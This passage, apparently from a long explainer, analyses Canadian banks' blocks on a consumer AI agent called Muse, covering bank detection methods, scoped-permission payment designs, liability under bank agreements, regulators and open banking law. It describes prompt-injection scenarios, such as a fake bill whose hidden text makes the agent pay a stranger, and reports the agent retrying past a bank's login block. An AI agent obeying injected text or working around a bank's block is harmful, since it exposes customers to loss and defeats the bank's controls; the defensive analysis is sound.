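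Muse's approval prompt does not protect against a stolen password, because the thief can log in from another computer without using Muse. It also does not stop a fraudster who runs an agent, because the fraudster receives the prompt and approves the payment. The customer gives approval in Meta's app, so the bank's fraud detection gets no additional information. Meta could have Muse identify itself and send the bank proof of what the customer approved, but the bank would need a way to receive and check that proof.

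## How can banks block agents, or let them in safely?

A bank has to recognise an agent before it can block it, and agents like Muse don't reliably identify themselves. Kelvin Chen, head of policy at the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, told American Banker that digital banking used to have one rule, "Keep the bots out", and that banks now have to work out which bots are good. The older defences mostly target scripts that try thousands of stolen passwords, whereas a personal AI agent usually logs in with one correct password and the customer's consent.

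### What a bank can observe

Every request to a website comes from a network address, and public registries list the company that holds each block of addresses. A bank can therefore usually tell whether a request comes from a home internet provider or a cloud company. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so the network address is probably the strongest sign a bank has that a request comes from Muse.

The login page can also collect details of the device and browser, such as the browser version, screen size and graphics hardware. The bank compares these with earlier logins and looks for the small file, called a cookie, that it left on the customer's device last time. A virtual machine in a data centre will usually look unfamiliar.

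Behaviour gives a third set of clues. The fraud detection company BioCatch uses neural networks to look for anomalies, such as signs that someone is controlling the session through a remote access tool. Its chief executive, Gadi Mazor, told American Banker that once the software finds an agent, the second step is to judge whether the agent is malicious, which includes checking whether criminals on the dark web are using the same agent.

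An agent could declare what it is in the line of text that a browser sends to name itself. But any program can send any name, so the declaration alone doesn't prove what the program is.

| What the bank observes | Agent in a data centre | Agent on the customer's own device | People who can look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network origin | A cloud company's address | The customer's usual address | Users of a VPN or an employer's remote desktop |
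| Device and browser | An unfamiliar virtual machine | A device the bank already knows | Customers with a new phone or strict privacy settings |
| Behaviour | Automated for most of the session | A mixture of the customer's actions and the agent's | Users of screen readers, voice control or password managers |
| Declared identity | Only what the agent company chooses to send | Often just the name of the ordinary browser | Does not apply |

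An agent on the customer's own laptop is much harder to recognise. It uses the same home connection and browser as the customer, and it might not start work until the customer has typed the password. Network and device checks then find nothing unusual, so the bank has only a few clicks in the middle of a session to judge by. RBC's wording covers these agents as well as Muse, so the bank probably can't fully enforce its rule.

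A bank can't simply block everything that looks automated, because some legitimate tools look automated too (see the last column of the table). A blind customer's screen reader moves through a page without a mouse, and a password manager fills in a long password instantly. Budgeting apps that rely on screen scraping resemble agents even more closely, and a bank that wants to avoid blocking them has to keep a list of the ones it allows.

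Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms while agents are rare. As a made-up example, suppose a bank has a million logins a day and agents make 1,000 of them. A detector that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 0.5% of people would flag 950 agents and about 5,000 people, so more than four in five flags would be wrong. The bank could reduce false alarms by acting only on the strongest signs, such as a data centre address, but then it would miss more agents.

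### What a bank can do about a suspicious session

A bank can block an agent as early as the login page, by refusing to load it. Nobody has entered a username at that point, so the bank can judge the connection and the device but can't compare them with a particular customer's habits.

After the username, the bank can ask for further proof, such as a one-time code or a fingerprint check in its app. This works well against a thief who doesn't have the customer's phone, but much less well against an agent the customer has chosen to use, because the customer will supply the code. The bank can then tell that the customer is taking part, but not whether the customer or the agent is operating the site.

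A bank can also ask the customer. When BioCatch finds an agent in a session, it messages the customer to ask whether they authorize the agent to act for them. If they say yes, BioCatch tells the bank that the agent is approved. A bank willing to admit some agents could start building a permission system from these approvals, but at a bank that bans all third-party agents, a yes only confirms that the customer is breaking the rule.

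Banks could also let the session run and stop only suspicious payments. A false alarm would then delay the customer's payment without locking them out of the account. But the agent would already have seen the balances, so this wouldn't achieve what RBC says it is doing, which is keeping agents out of the pages behind the login. Ending the session stops the agent from reading more, though it may cut off a real customer halfway through a transfer.

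RBC declined to discuss its methods with Chouiekh before the decision, and news coverage since doesn't describe them either. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of checks would help criminals. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how much of RBC's block is technical.

### A test at OCBC

Some of the best public evidence on how such a block performs comes from Singapore. Hadar Michaelis, OCBC's head of technology information security, told Koh and Chee of *The Straits Times* that the bank has safeguards to detect agents and stop them from entering its internet and mobile banking or acting autonomously there.

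In the newspaper's test, published in early December 2026, OCBC's site first blocked Muse from the login page, but Muse kept trying until it reached the page and asked for the user's credentials. The initial refusal is good evidence that OCBC has a technical block that can work before anyone types a username. Muse's later success shows that the block was unreliable against one of the best-known agents, which should be among the easier ones to detect because it runs in a data centre. Koh and Chee don't explain why a later attempt worked. OCBC's checks may have had a gap, or something may have changed between attempts.

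The test doesn't show that Muse could have got into the account, because the report ends at the request for credentials. OCBC may have further checks at login or before a payment. Michaelis's description of the safeguards suggests it does, since it covers activity inside the service as well as access to it. One newspaper's trial of one agent at one bank also can't establish a success rate, and it provides no evidence about RBC's controls.

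Muse's persistence could even help a bank, which can treat repeated attempts after a refusal as a further sign of automation.

In Singapore, Standard Chartered and OCBC both block third-party agents from their systems. DBS discourages customers from giving agents their credentials, but its spokesman would not say whether it blocks agents. UOB has also warned customers not to share credentials with agents.

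DBS and Standard Chartered are also looking for ways to let agents in. DBS is studying how customers could safely use them for lower-risk transactions, and Standard Chartered is looking into "safe and governed pathways" for agents that make transactions for organisations. Neither description is detailed enough to be a design, but other secure systems already use the main parts one would need.

### The parts of a permitted route

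The bank first needs to verify which agent is calling, and it can do so with a digital signature. The agent company creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Its software uses the private key to sign each request together with the time, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. Nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature, and the time lets the bank reject an old request that someone has copied and resent. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard for signing web requests this way, has existed since 2024.

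A valid signature from Meta would prove that a request came from Meta's system, but not that the customer had asked for anything, so the bank also needs the customer's permission. The customer could give it through a revocable token like those used for API access, with limits on the task, the amount of money and the time.

The bank enforces these limits on its own servers, so they hold even if the agent makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. The bank also doesn't have to trust Meta's description of Sentinel.

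For a payment, the bank can also ask the customer for fresh approval in its own app. Unlike Muse's own prompt, the app can show the payee and amount from the payment order the bank received, and the approval can be valid only for those details. European rules already require approval to be tied to the payment in this way for many online payments.

The last part is a log in which the bank records the agent, permission, request and approval for each transaction. The two companies could compare this log with Muse's own audit trail to check whether the bank received what the agent sent.

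### The C$180 bill on this route

Suppose the customer's bank offers such a route. The customer logs in, selects Muse and allows it to pay one saved payee, the electricity company, up to C$250 a month from the chequing account. The permission expires after a year and doesn't let Muse see transactions or other accounts.

When the bill arrives, Muse finds the amount in the customer's email and sends the bank a signed request to pay C$180. The bank checks the signature, the token, the payee, the monthly total and the expiry date. Then, in its own app, it shows the customer the payee and the amount. The customer approves with a fingerprint, and the bank makes the payment and records it. Muse never opens the login page or handles the password.

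If Muse mistakenly requests C$1,800, the bank refuses because the sum is over the limit. If Muse tries to pay the same bill twice, the bank also refuses the second payment, which would bring the month's total to C$360. A fake bill with hidden instructions to pay another account fails because the permission names a single payee. A thief who stole the token would also need Meta's private key, and even with both could do little more than ask the customer to approve a payment to the electricity company.

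Some errors would still get through. Muse could misread the bill and request C$240, which is within the limit, and the customer might approve it without looking closely. A customer who finds the limits tedious may also set a high ceiling and allow any payee, which brings back much of the original risk.

The route also makes a personal agent less useful. Muse could pay this bill, but it would need many more permissions to handle a request to "sort out my finances". The agent also saves less time if the customer has to approve every payment. A bank could require fresh approval only for new payees and larger payments.

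BioCatch's Mazor similarly told American Banker that banks could admit all agents, block all of them, or detect each agent's intent and let the well-intentioned ones act within limits, such as deductions of up to $100. A $100 limit would exclude the C$180 bill, but it would also keep the loss from any one mistake small.

An agent can avoid online banking altogether by paying bills by card. Koh and Chee's newspaper has also reported that Visa and Mastercard are working with AXS, a Singapore payments company, to let agents pay bills without logging in to several apps. A card payment can have its own limits, as the one-time card numbers that Muse gets from Link already do. An agent can pay the electricity bill this way only if the utility, or an intermediary such as AXS, accepts cards.

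### What regulators recommend

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has recommended some of the same measures. With support from Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), it urged financial institutions to verify AI agents' identities and restrict their access to sensitive information, Chouiekh reported. The FSB's final guidance, published on October 15, 2026, also calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). For example, an agent could be required to seek approval only when a payee is new or a sum is large.

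The FSB also removed an earlier suggestion that institutions treat AI as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it instead warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", which is similar to RBC's worry about agents that go beyond what customers expect.

These recommendations don't settle the dispute over Muse, however. The Financial Stability Board's decisions are not binding, and its June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes its 12 practices as a menu for institutions that are adopting AI themselves. A bank can test and switch off an agent that it runs. With an agent that a customer got from Meta, it can only check who is connecting and limit what the agent may do. An employee would often approve the actions of a bank's own agent, but Muse's actions have to be approved by the customer,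 who has no training in spotting a bad payment.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) has the same limitation, since it is about systems in critical infrastructure and defence. It does accept that agents can automate "repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks". A capped monthly payment to one electricity company reasonably fits that description, unlike open-ended access to a full banking session, and it resembles the lower-risk transactions that DBS is studying.

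OSFI may go beyond advice. *Canada's banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* (Chouiekh, 2026) reports that its superintendent, Peter Routledge, said on October 7 that OSFI was considering an AI "safety code" with minimum standards for how banks use AI. He cited autonomous agents that operate with minimal human oversight as one reason, and said the code would probably build on OSFI's work with the FSB. OSFI had no draft or approved timeline, and consultation could begin in spring at the earliest. Because the plan concerns banks' own use of AI, the code may not cover customers' agents.

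### Would this satisfy RBC?

Before the decision, Bruce Ross, RBC's head of AI, called for sufficient safeguards, but his reported remarks did not list them, so his call is too general to test. He also demanded that RBC be able to prevent unauthorized activity by agents, which the permitted route would largely allow. The bank would know which agent was making a request and refuse anything outside the permission, and the customer would confirm the payment in the bank's own app. Lee Zhu Kuang, UOB's head of innovation, similarly told Koh and Chee that customer consent, authentication and the auditability of agents' actions must mature before wide adoption.

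Ross also wanted to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. A log could show that Muse requested C$240, that the bill was for C$180 and that the customer approved the higher sum, but whether the customer, Meta or the bank should bear the C$60 difference depends on contracts and the law. DBS's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, has said that every bank now has to check whether its terms treat a customer's agent as the customer or as a third party.

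## Who bears the loss when an agent errs in Canada?

The banks' standard agreements mostly put the loss on the customer. RBC and TD both promise to reimburse unauthorized transactions, roughly those that the customer neither made nor permitted, but both refuse to reimburse a customer who has shared a password. Federal law limits what a person can lose through unauthorized use of a credit card, but not through a bill payment from a chequing account.

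### RBC's guarantee

RBC's *Electronic Access Agreement* applies to everyone who uses its online or mobile banking for a personal account. The version from January 2026 has no date on it and no clause about AI agents. In a part called the Digital Banking Security Guarantee, RBC promises to reimburse losses from transactions that:

- happen after the customer has told RBC that someone may know their credentials, or has reported suspicious activity;
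- happen because the customer was the victim of fraud, theft, trickery or force, if this "can be shown" and the customer reports it immediately and cooperates;
- result from negligence by RBC, its employees or its service providers.

The exceptions override all of these. RBC won't pay if the customer shares a password or verification code, or breaks any other obligation in the agreement. It also won't pay if the customer consents to, contributes to, provides instructions for or authorizes the transaction "in any way".

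A customer who types a password into Muse's browser has probably shared it, because the browser runs on Meta's computer and RBC forbids disclosure to "anyone". If Meta encrypts that computer as planned, the customer would have a better argument that they did not share the password.

RBC makes one exception for third-party services. Customers may give their password to an "aggregator", such as a budgeting app that shows several accounts in one place, but RBC accepts no responsibility for resulting losses and can shut the aggregator out. Muse doesn't qualify because RBC's definition of an aggregator excludes any company that "does transactions on your behalf".

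RBC's *Always Practice Safe Banking* also contains a shorter version of the guarantee. It covers losses from technical failures in RBC's systems, which the full agreement leaves out. It also lacks the full agreement's exception for customers who "provide instructions for" a transaction. That phrase could matter a great deal, since someone who asks Muse to pay a bill has given instructions without touching the payment form. The short version refers readers to the agreement for the full terms, so the agreement probably prevails.

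### TD's six conditions

TD's *Digital Banking Agreement* doesn't mention AI agents either. It carries the code 1024, which probably means October 2024. TD was still using it in July 2025 but may have replaced it since.

TD starts by making the customer responsible for everything that "you or anyone else does using your Credentials". It then reimburses a loss only if its own investigation finds that the customer:

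- met every security responsibility in the agreement, including prompt notice to TD;
- did not carry out the transaction, because someone else did;
- did not benefit from it;
- did nothing fraudulent, criminal or dishonest in connection with it;
- did not consent to it, contribute to it or authorize it in any way;
- cooperated fully with the investigation.

Customers who use Muse would usually have trouble meeting the first condition. TD forbids customers to disclose credentials to anyone, including relatives, other financial institutions and a person who holds their power of attorney, and it makes no exception for budgeting apps. Since the ban covers even someone with legal authority over the customer's money, it surely covers an AI agent.

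A customer who never gave Muse the banking password could still break some of TD's other rules. Customers must not keep messages from TD where others can see them, and they must turn off text message previews on the phone that receives their security codes. Someone who lets Muse read their email or phone notifications might break one of these rules without thinking of it as banking.

The wording is less clear for the other two blocking banks, CIBC and BMO. CIBC's *Electronic Access Agreement* makes customers liable when they contribute to someone else's unauthorized use, for example by voluntarily disclosing passwords. If the account has overdraft protection, the customer can owe more than the balance. BMO's electronic banking guarantee covers unauthorized transactions, according to a spokesperson quoted in Milenio Stadium's *Online banking agreements protect banks, hold customers liable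 for losses, expert says*, but the article is undated and BMO has since issued new agreements.

### Have the banks added wording on AI agents?

No bank is confirmed to have added such wording in October or November 2026. BMO's *Agreements, Bank Plans and Fees for Everyday Banking* (2026) took effect on June 2, before Muse existed as a product. CIBC (2025) amended its agreement in November 2025 to add terms for travel bookings through Expedia. News reports on the block describe a staff memo, statements and articles for customers, but no contract changes.

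RBC and TD must give customers at least 30 days' written notice of an amendment. If RBC had sent notice on October 27, its new terms could have started on November 26 at the earliest. If TD had sent notice on November 4, its earliest start date would have been December 4.

The banks may not need to amend their agreements. RBC's guarantee doesn't cover customers who disregard "any instructions we may provide" about online banking. RBC also requires customers to regularly read the security sections of its website, which arguably include its article about third-party agents. TD can add security responsibilities "from time to time", and customers must comply with them.

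Each bank could therefore argue that its article already binds customers. A customer could reply that an educational article is not an instruction, and Canadian courts generally interpret an ambiguous standard contract against the company that wrote it.

### Protections outside the contract

The customer's legal position depends on how the money leaves the account.

| Payment method | Main source of protection | What the customer can lose | Effect of sharing credentials |
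|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Bank Act | Up to C$50 for unauthorized use | The limit still applies unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| Debit card with PIN | Debit card code of practice | Nothing, if the loss was beyond the customer's control | A customer who voluntarily discloses the PIN can be liable |
| Online transfer or bill payment | The bank's agreement and general contract law | No fixed limit in federal law | Defeats the guarantee at RBC and TD, as written |

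The federal Bank Act limits a customer's liability for unauthorized credit card use to C$50, unless the customer showed gross negligence (in Quebec, gross fault) in protecting the card or its details. This limit could help someone whose agent pays through Link with a one-time number backed by a Canadian bank's credit card. However, it is untested whether giving card details to an AI agent is gross negligence, or whether a charge for the wrong amount by the customer's own agent counts as unauthorized use.

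The banks have agreed to follow the Canadian Code of Practice for Consumer Debit Card Services, which protects cardholders who are victims of fraud, theft or trickery and report it promptly. RBC's guarantee uses very similar language. But the code applies to cards used with a PIN at bank machines and shop terminals, so it does not cover a payment that Muse makes after logging in to online banking, even if the customer's username is a debit card number.

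**Online transfers and bill payments** have neither protection, so the bank's agreement matters most. Bank of America has given its US customers a similar warning about liability for agents, though "subject to applicable consumer protections" (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*).

A court can still refuse to apply a harsh term. In *Uber v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a standard-form arbitration clause as unconscionable, and Quebec's Civil Code lets courts void or reduce abusive clauses in consumer contracts. But in *Du v. Jameson Bank* (2017), a fraudster used a customer's hacked email account to order transfers, and an Ontario court dismissed the customer's claim because the contract let the bank act on emailed instructions.

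The Financial Consumer Agency of Canada enforces the Bank Act's consumer rules and monitors the debit card code. It can act against a bank that breaks them, but it doesn't get customers their money back, as TD's agreement states. To try to recover money, a customer complains to the bank and then to the Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments (OBSI), which can recommend compensation.

If a bank hasn't given its final answer to a complaint within 56 days, the customer can take the complaint to OBSI. A complaint made on October 21, around the time Muse became available in Canada, would normally reach OBSI in mid-December. A ruling on Muse by early December is therefore very unlikely, and the two examples below depend on how a court or OBSI would interpret untested wording.

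The Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation protects eligible deposits when a member bank fails, but it does not cover fraud or mistaken payments. Some people buy personal cyber insurance, which the Insurance Bureau of Canada says in Global News' *If an AI hack targets your bank account* has become more popular over the past two years. Whether it covers a payment by the customer's own agent would depend on the policy's wording.

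### What might Meta owe?

Meta provides products such as Facebook "as is" under its general terms of service, which limit its liability to the greater of US$100 or what the user paid Meta in the previous twelve months. Muse may have separate terms. If they set the same limit, someone who uses Muse for free could recover at most US$100 under the contract.

Canadian law might not let Meta rely on that limit. Quebec's Consumer Protection Act prohibits a merchant from excluding liability for its own acts. Ontario's consumer law requires services to be of reasonably acceptable quality, but only if the consumer paid for them, and most of what Muse does is free. Meta also may not be able to require users to sue in a US court. In *Douez v. Facebook* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada let a British Columbia user sue in her home province despite a clause that required her to sue in California.

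Meta would have trouble arguing that Muse alone was to blame. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund. British Columbia's small-claims tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot was dealing with Air Canada's customer on the airline's own website, whereas Muse would have made its mistake while using another company's website on the customer's behalf.

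A customer would probably have to prove that Meta was careless, which takes more than proof that Muse made a mistake.

### Muse pays C$1,800 to the electricity company

If Muse misreads the C$180 bill and pays the right company C$1,800, the company will probably refund the extra C$1,620 or keep it as a credit, which would cover nine more bills of the same size. The lasting loss is likely to be smaller, perhaps overdraft interest or a fee because the rent payment bounced.

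The customer authorized a payment to this company, but for a tenth of the amount. Under the agreements, the payment probably still counts as authorized. RBC treats any instruction given with the customer's credentials as if the customer had signed it, and excludes transactions for which the customer provided instructions. TD assumes such instructions come from the customer, and warns that a bill payment may be irreversible even if the customer reports an error. At TD, the credit on the electricity account could also count as a benefit to the customer, which would rule out reimbursement.

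It is untested whether a court would split the payment and treat only C$180 as authorized. Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act allows "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step, to form contracts, but it doesn't settle who pays when a customer's own program enters the wrong amount.

Sharing the password would also disqualify the customer from both guarantees, but the customer would probably lose this claim even without having shared it. RBC and TD would each tell the customer to sort out the credit with the electricity company.

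The claim against Meta would depend on what the approval prompt showed. If Muse displayed C$1,800 and the customer approved it, Meta can argue that the customer could have stopped the payment. If Muse displayed C$180 and then entered C$1,800, the customer has a much better case, with Muse's audit trail as evidence. The US$100 limit might not matter if the only loss is a bank fee.

### An attacker gets the C$1,800

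Suppose a fake bill contains a prompt injection, and Muse sends C$1,800 to a stranger by Interac e-Transfer, a service for sending money between Canadian bank accounts. If the stranger has set up automatic deposit, the money arrives without a security question, and TD warns that such a transfer is final.

The customer chose neither the recipient nor the amount, so this payment is unauthorized in the ordinary sense of the word. It also seems to fit RBC's promise to reimburse victims of fraud. RBC could reply that it received a valid instruction under the customer's credentials. The customer would have an even harder case if Muse had presented a misleading summary and the customer had approved it. How far approval of a false summary authorizes the real payment is untested.

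RBC has a simpler defence, which is that the customer shared the password. Neither RBC's exception nor TD's first condition requires the sharing to have caused the loss. CIBC's wording does require the customer to have contributed, but Muse couldn't have made the transfer without the login. On a plain reading, the customer would bear the loss at all three banks.

The customer's best reply may be that the bank was negligent. The bank might have seen a login from Meta's cloud, then allowed an unusually large transfer to a new recipient. A bank that had announced a block on agents would have to explain why it let the transfer through.

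This argument looks stronger at TD. TD accepts that it may be liable for losses "if, and to the extent" its negligence caused them, and it states this separately from the six conditions. RBC's guarantee also covers negligence, but the exception for shared credentials overrides it. According to 凤凰网, RBC's staff memo mentioned legal liability as a risk, which may include claims like this one.

Reporting quickly can limit further losses. TD may be liable for losses that occur after the customer reports that someone else knows the credentials, so TD could bear the loss from a second transfer the next day. RBC makes a similar promise, again subject to its exceptions.

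Meta faces more legal risk here than in the first example because it built Sentinel partly to stop this type of attack. If Muse sent C$1,800 to a new recipient without asking, the customer could argue that Meta failed to deliver a safeguard it had advertised. But a US$100 limit would leave most of the loss uncovered. The attacker owes the whole sum, but the customer can recover it from them only if they are found.

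Who bears the loss is least certain when an agent works in the customer's own browser after the customer has logged in. The customer may not have shared a password or code with anyone, which would remove the banks' simplest defence. RBC could still point to its exception for devices with software that can expose banking information, or argue that the customer contributed to the loss by letting the agent into the session. TD requires customers not to leave a device unattended while logged in, so a customer who steps away while the agent works would probably break that rule. But if the customer was watching and the transfer went through too quickly to stop, TD would have to decide whether "someone other than you" includes software.

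## Do Canadian customers have a right to give an agent access?

Canadian customers do not yet have a right to give an agent access to their accounts. Parliament passed a law in March 2026 that will let customers direct their bank to share account data with approved companies, but the system had not started by early December. When it starts, it will allow only read access, so customers still won't have a right to let an agent pay a bill. For now, banks mostly decide for themselves whether an agent may enter an account.

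### The law and its timetable

Canada's version of open banking is called consumer-driven banking. The *Consumer-Driven Banking Act* (Minister of Justice, 2026) requires a bank to share a customer's data with another "participating entity" if the customer tells it to. Participating entities are the large banks that the finance minister names and any company accredited by the Bank of Canada, the country's central bank, which also supervises the system.

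This duty to share was not in force on June 17, and the minister had not named any banks by then. The Act can't operate without regulations, which the Department of Finance published in draft in the Canada Gazette on June 27 as *Consumer-Driven Banking Regulations* (2026). McLauchlan (2026) noted at the time, in *Feds release proposed open banking regulations*, that they had no clear launch date. Duncan (2026) writes in *Canada’s proposed Consumer-Driven Banking Regulations* that they will take effect in stages, beginning with accreditation. On December 1, Sandle (2026) still described the launch in *Q&A* as yet to come.

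One cause of the delay was a dispute over who should write the technical standard for the banks' APIs. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX) was the obvious candidate because its standard is the most widely used in North America, but it is American, and Canada was in a trade war with the United States. The government chose FDX on November 20, after FDX had set up a Canadian council that makes its own decisions, according to Brownell (2026) in *Ottawa chooses the U.S.-based Financial Data Exchange*. Nichols (2026) reported in *Canada to appoint US-based Financial Data Exchange to set technical standards* that the government also made the banking ombudsman, OBSI, the complaints body for the new system.

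| Part of the system | Status in early December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to share data (read access) | Passed in March 2026; not yet operating | No launch date when the draft regulations appeared |
| Regulations | Draft published June 27; 60-day comment period over | In stages, starting with accreditation |
| Technical standard | FDX chosen November 20 | None given |
| Payments and other actions (write access) | Not part of the first phase | Government aimed in 2025 to legislate by mid-2027 |
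| Ban on screen scraping | In the Act, but not in force | After more consultation |

### Could Meta get Muse approved?

The Bank of Canada will accredit companies, not their software, so Meta would have to apply. Under the draft regulations, Meta would pay C$2,500 and show that it has a place of business in Canada, insurance or a similar guarantee, a complaints procedure and adequate data security. The security requirements, which include encryption, access control and incident response, protect data from intruders but don't measure how reliably an AI agent follows instructions.

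The finance minister can also review any applicant on national security grounds. The minister would have 60 days to decide whether to hold a review and 180 days to carry it out, and could extend both periods. The whole process could therefore take eight months or more. After the dispute over FDX, an American company that wants Canadians' banking data might well face a review.

Some people run open-source agents on their own computers, with no company behind them. These customers couldn't use the Act to make a bank send data straight to their agent, because the Act requires banks to share data with participating entities but not with anyone else. Only an "entity", such as a corporation or a partnership, can get accreditation.

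If Meta did get accreditation, a bank would need a specific reason to refuse it data. The draft allows a refusal if:

- the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that sharing would cause the customer physical, psychological or financial harm;
- it has reasonable grounds to believe that sharing would endanger the system or a participant's computers;
- the account is blocked or suspended.

The bank would also have to report the refusal to the Bank of Canada. Established financial institutions had asked for broader exceptions to let them stop sharing data whenever a potential risk arose. The Department of Finance declined because broad exceptions would conflict with Canadians' new right to take their data to another company (data portability).

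RBC could argue to a regulator that AI agents as a group meet the test of financial harm, but in October it could decide alone. However, the Act would not force RBC to admit agents to its login page, so RBC could send data to Meta through an API and still keep its October block.

### Summarising spending and paying bills

Chouiekh reports that the proposed rules cover access to data but not the authorization of payments. That limit makes little difference to a customer who only wants Muse to summarise monthly spending. The Department of Finance Canada's *2024 Fall Economic Statement* (2024) lists budgeting tools that monitor spending and tools that manage all of a customer's subscriptions in one place among the intended uses of data access.

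The new system would be clearly better for this customer than handing over a password. Meta would ask for consent, which could last up to 12 months, and the bank would confirm the customer's identity with more than a password. The bank would have to provide at least 24 months of data on request, for free. Its connection would have to work 99.5% of the time each month, which allows about three and a half hours of unplanned outages.

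The customer would also have better protection against loss. If someone misused data shared under the Act, the customer would not be liable for a direct financial loss unless they had been grossly negligent in protecting their password. RBC's and TD's current guarantees exclude any customer who shares a password. Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, would have to describe how it planned to use the data and could generally use it only in those ways.

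The customer with the C$180 electricity bill would gain much less. Muse could check that the chequing account held enough money and that the customer hadn't already paid, but it couldn't send the payment. The Act requires banks to share data in a way that does not let the recipient edit it on the bank's servers, and the government describes the first phase as read-only. The customer would have to pay the bill themselves or let Muse use a card. The Act protects against losses from misuse of shared data, so it would not help if Muse paid the wrong amount by some other route.

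Write access requires at least one more law. The government has promised to legislate it by mid-2027, with bill payments as one of the examples (Duncan, 2025, *Canadian government commits to implementing Open Banking in Budget 2025*). Even if the law passes by then, customers may have to wait longer to make payments this way. Parliament passed the first part of the read access legislation in 2024, and customers still couldn't use read access more than two years later. In early November 2026, the government said it wanted to extend the same principles to telecommunications, transportation and other sectors, while the banking system remained delayed (Brownell, 2026, *Ottawa extends open banking principles to other sectors*).

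Canada's payment system is further along. *Canada finally gets real-time payments* (Sandle, 2026) reported on November 9 that the Real-Time Rail, which settles payments instantly, had arrived. This would make agents' payments faster once the law allows them, but it would also leave less time to stop a mistaken one.

### Is it consistent to tolerate screen scraping?

About nine million Canadians, more than one in five, use services that log in with their banking credentials, according to the Canada Gazette. The government calls the practice insecure. It breaches some big banks' terms, though those banks have mostly tolerated it.

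The Act contains a ban that is not yet in force. Under it, a company that provides a service to a customer could not "gain direct access to the consumer's data using the consumer's authentication information". The government wrote this with budgeting apps in mind, but it seems to describe Muse equally well when Muse logs in with a customer's password. The wording fits less well if an agent starts work in the customer's own browser after the customer has logged in, because the company may never have used the password. A company that broke the ban could face a fine of up to C$5 million.

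The government has been cautious about the ban for years. Julien Brazeau, a senior finance official, said at an event in 2024 that a ban could push people towards open banking, but that he worried about disrupting businesses that depend on scraping, The Logic reported. A spokesperson for the finance minister later said that the department would consult on timing once the new system was fully operational, and that the government might not end scraping completely, according to BetaKit's *The feds might outlaw screen-scraping. Is an outright ban the answer?*

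If the ban starts before write access does, an agent from a company like Meta may have no lawful way to pay a bill from a customer's bank account unless the bank chooses to offer one. The government could avoid this by writing an exception into the regulations.

At first glance, the banks seem inconsistent, because a budgeting app and an agent may hold the same password, and a thief who stole it from either could empty the account.

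The best reason to treat agents differently from scrapers is that an agent can act, whereas most scrapers only read. If a scraper's script goes wrong, the budgeting app shows the wrong total. An agent decides what to click as it goes, so it can make a payment by mistake. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which hidden text in a transaction description could cause it to send money to a stranger. A fixed script wouldn't follow those instructions.

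RBC made this distinction in the aggregator exception of its January 2026 agreement, before Muse existed. This is fairly good evidence that RBC did not invent it in October to keep Meta out. TD is harder to defend on this point because its agreement has no exception for budgeting apps.

But the distinction doesn't justify RBC's entire block, which also covers an agent that only checks a balance. A budgeting app may do the same thing with the same password. RBC could reply that it can't limit an agent to reading account information once the agent is logged in, but it can't limit a budgeting app that way either. The remaining difference is how likely each is to do something else, and the agent does seem riskier in that respect.

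Banks probably tolerate scraping but block agents partly because far more people rely on scraping. RBC says only a small portion of its clients use agents, so blocking them now does the bank little harm, whereas blocking scraping would break apps for millions of people. That doesn't make scraping safe. Established financial institutions asked the government to prohibit insecure methods of sharing data, so they have not been defending scraping in principle.

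### Are the banks also protecting their hold on customers?

A bank benefits when its customers don't shop around. Suppose a customer keeps C$10,000 in a chequing account that pays no interest, while another bank pays 2.5% on savings. An agent that moved the money would earn the customer C$250 a year, and the first bank would lose a cheap source of funds. An agent could also compare mortgage rates at renewal or find an account with lower fees. The customer might also stop opening the bank's app, where the bank advertises its own products.

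The Department of Finance made a general version of this argument in its case for the regulations, writing that incumbents hold and control most financial data and that the lack of rules for sharing it stifles competition. It estimated the new system's benefits at C$13.2 billion over ten years and its costs at C$457.7 million, though it called the benefit estimate preliminary and illustrative. The Competition Bureau, which enforces Canada's competition law, argued in a 2017 study of financial technology that more open access to data would help customers compare products and switch. Both were writing about data sharing in general before Muse launched, so neither was accusing the banks of blocking agents for commercial reasons.

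RBC has its own AI products to protect. In 2017 it launched NOMI, a set of tools in its app that analyses customers' spending and can move small amounts into savings automatically. Its October block applies only to third-party agents, so RBC can still offer a more capable agent itself. Chouiekh reports that the bank expects AI to generate between C$700 million and C$1 billion in enterprise value by fiscal 2027. That target covers AI throughout the bank, so it doesn't show how much RBC expects to earn from an assistant for customers, or how much it might lose to Muse.

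Wealthsimple, which plans to connect ChatGPT and Claude to its clients' accounts, has the opposite incentive. It is trying to win customers from the big banks and gains if switching gets easier. Its decision therefore isn't neutral evidence that agents are safe.

The banks can reasonably reply that they are responsible for the accounts and can't inspect or switch off an agent that Meta runs. In the government's consultations, established financial institutions asked for strict accreditation and a clear division of liability, and an agent that logs in with a password comes with neither. Banks that block agents at the login page, including CIBC, are also helping to develop the alternative, a standard for APIs. Heather Davis, a senior director at CIBC, co-chairs the new FDX council for this work with Jessica Oliver of Wealthsimple, according to Brownell.

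Experts told Global News that open banking could also help the large banks by letting them collect data from rivals' customers who agree to share it.

It is also unclear who would benefit from more open access for agents. Arguments about open banking usually present the beneficiary as a small company with a better budgeting app, but Meta is far larger than any Canadian bank. If millions of people let Muse choose their savings account, Meta would gain a great deal of influence over which banks get customers. Agents could still save customers money, as Forster notes, but competition might then depend on how Muse ranks its recommendations.

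### How to tell the motives apart

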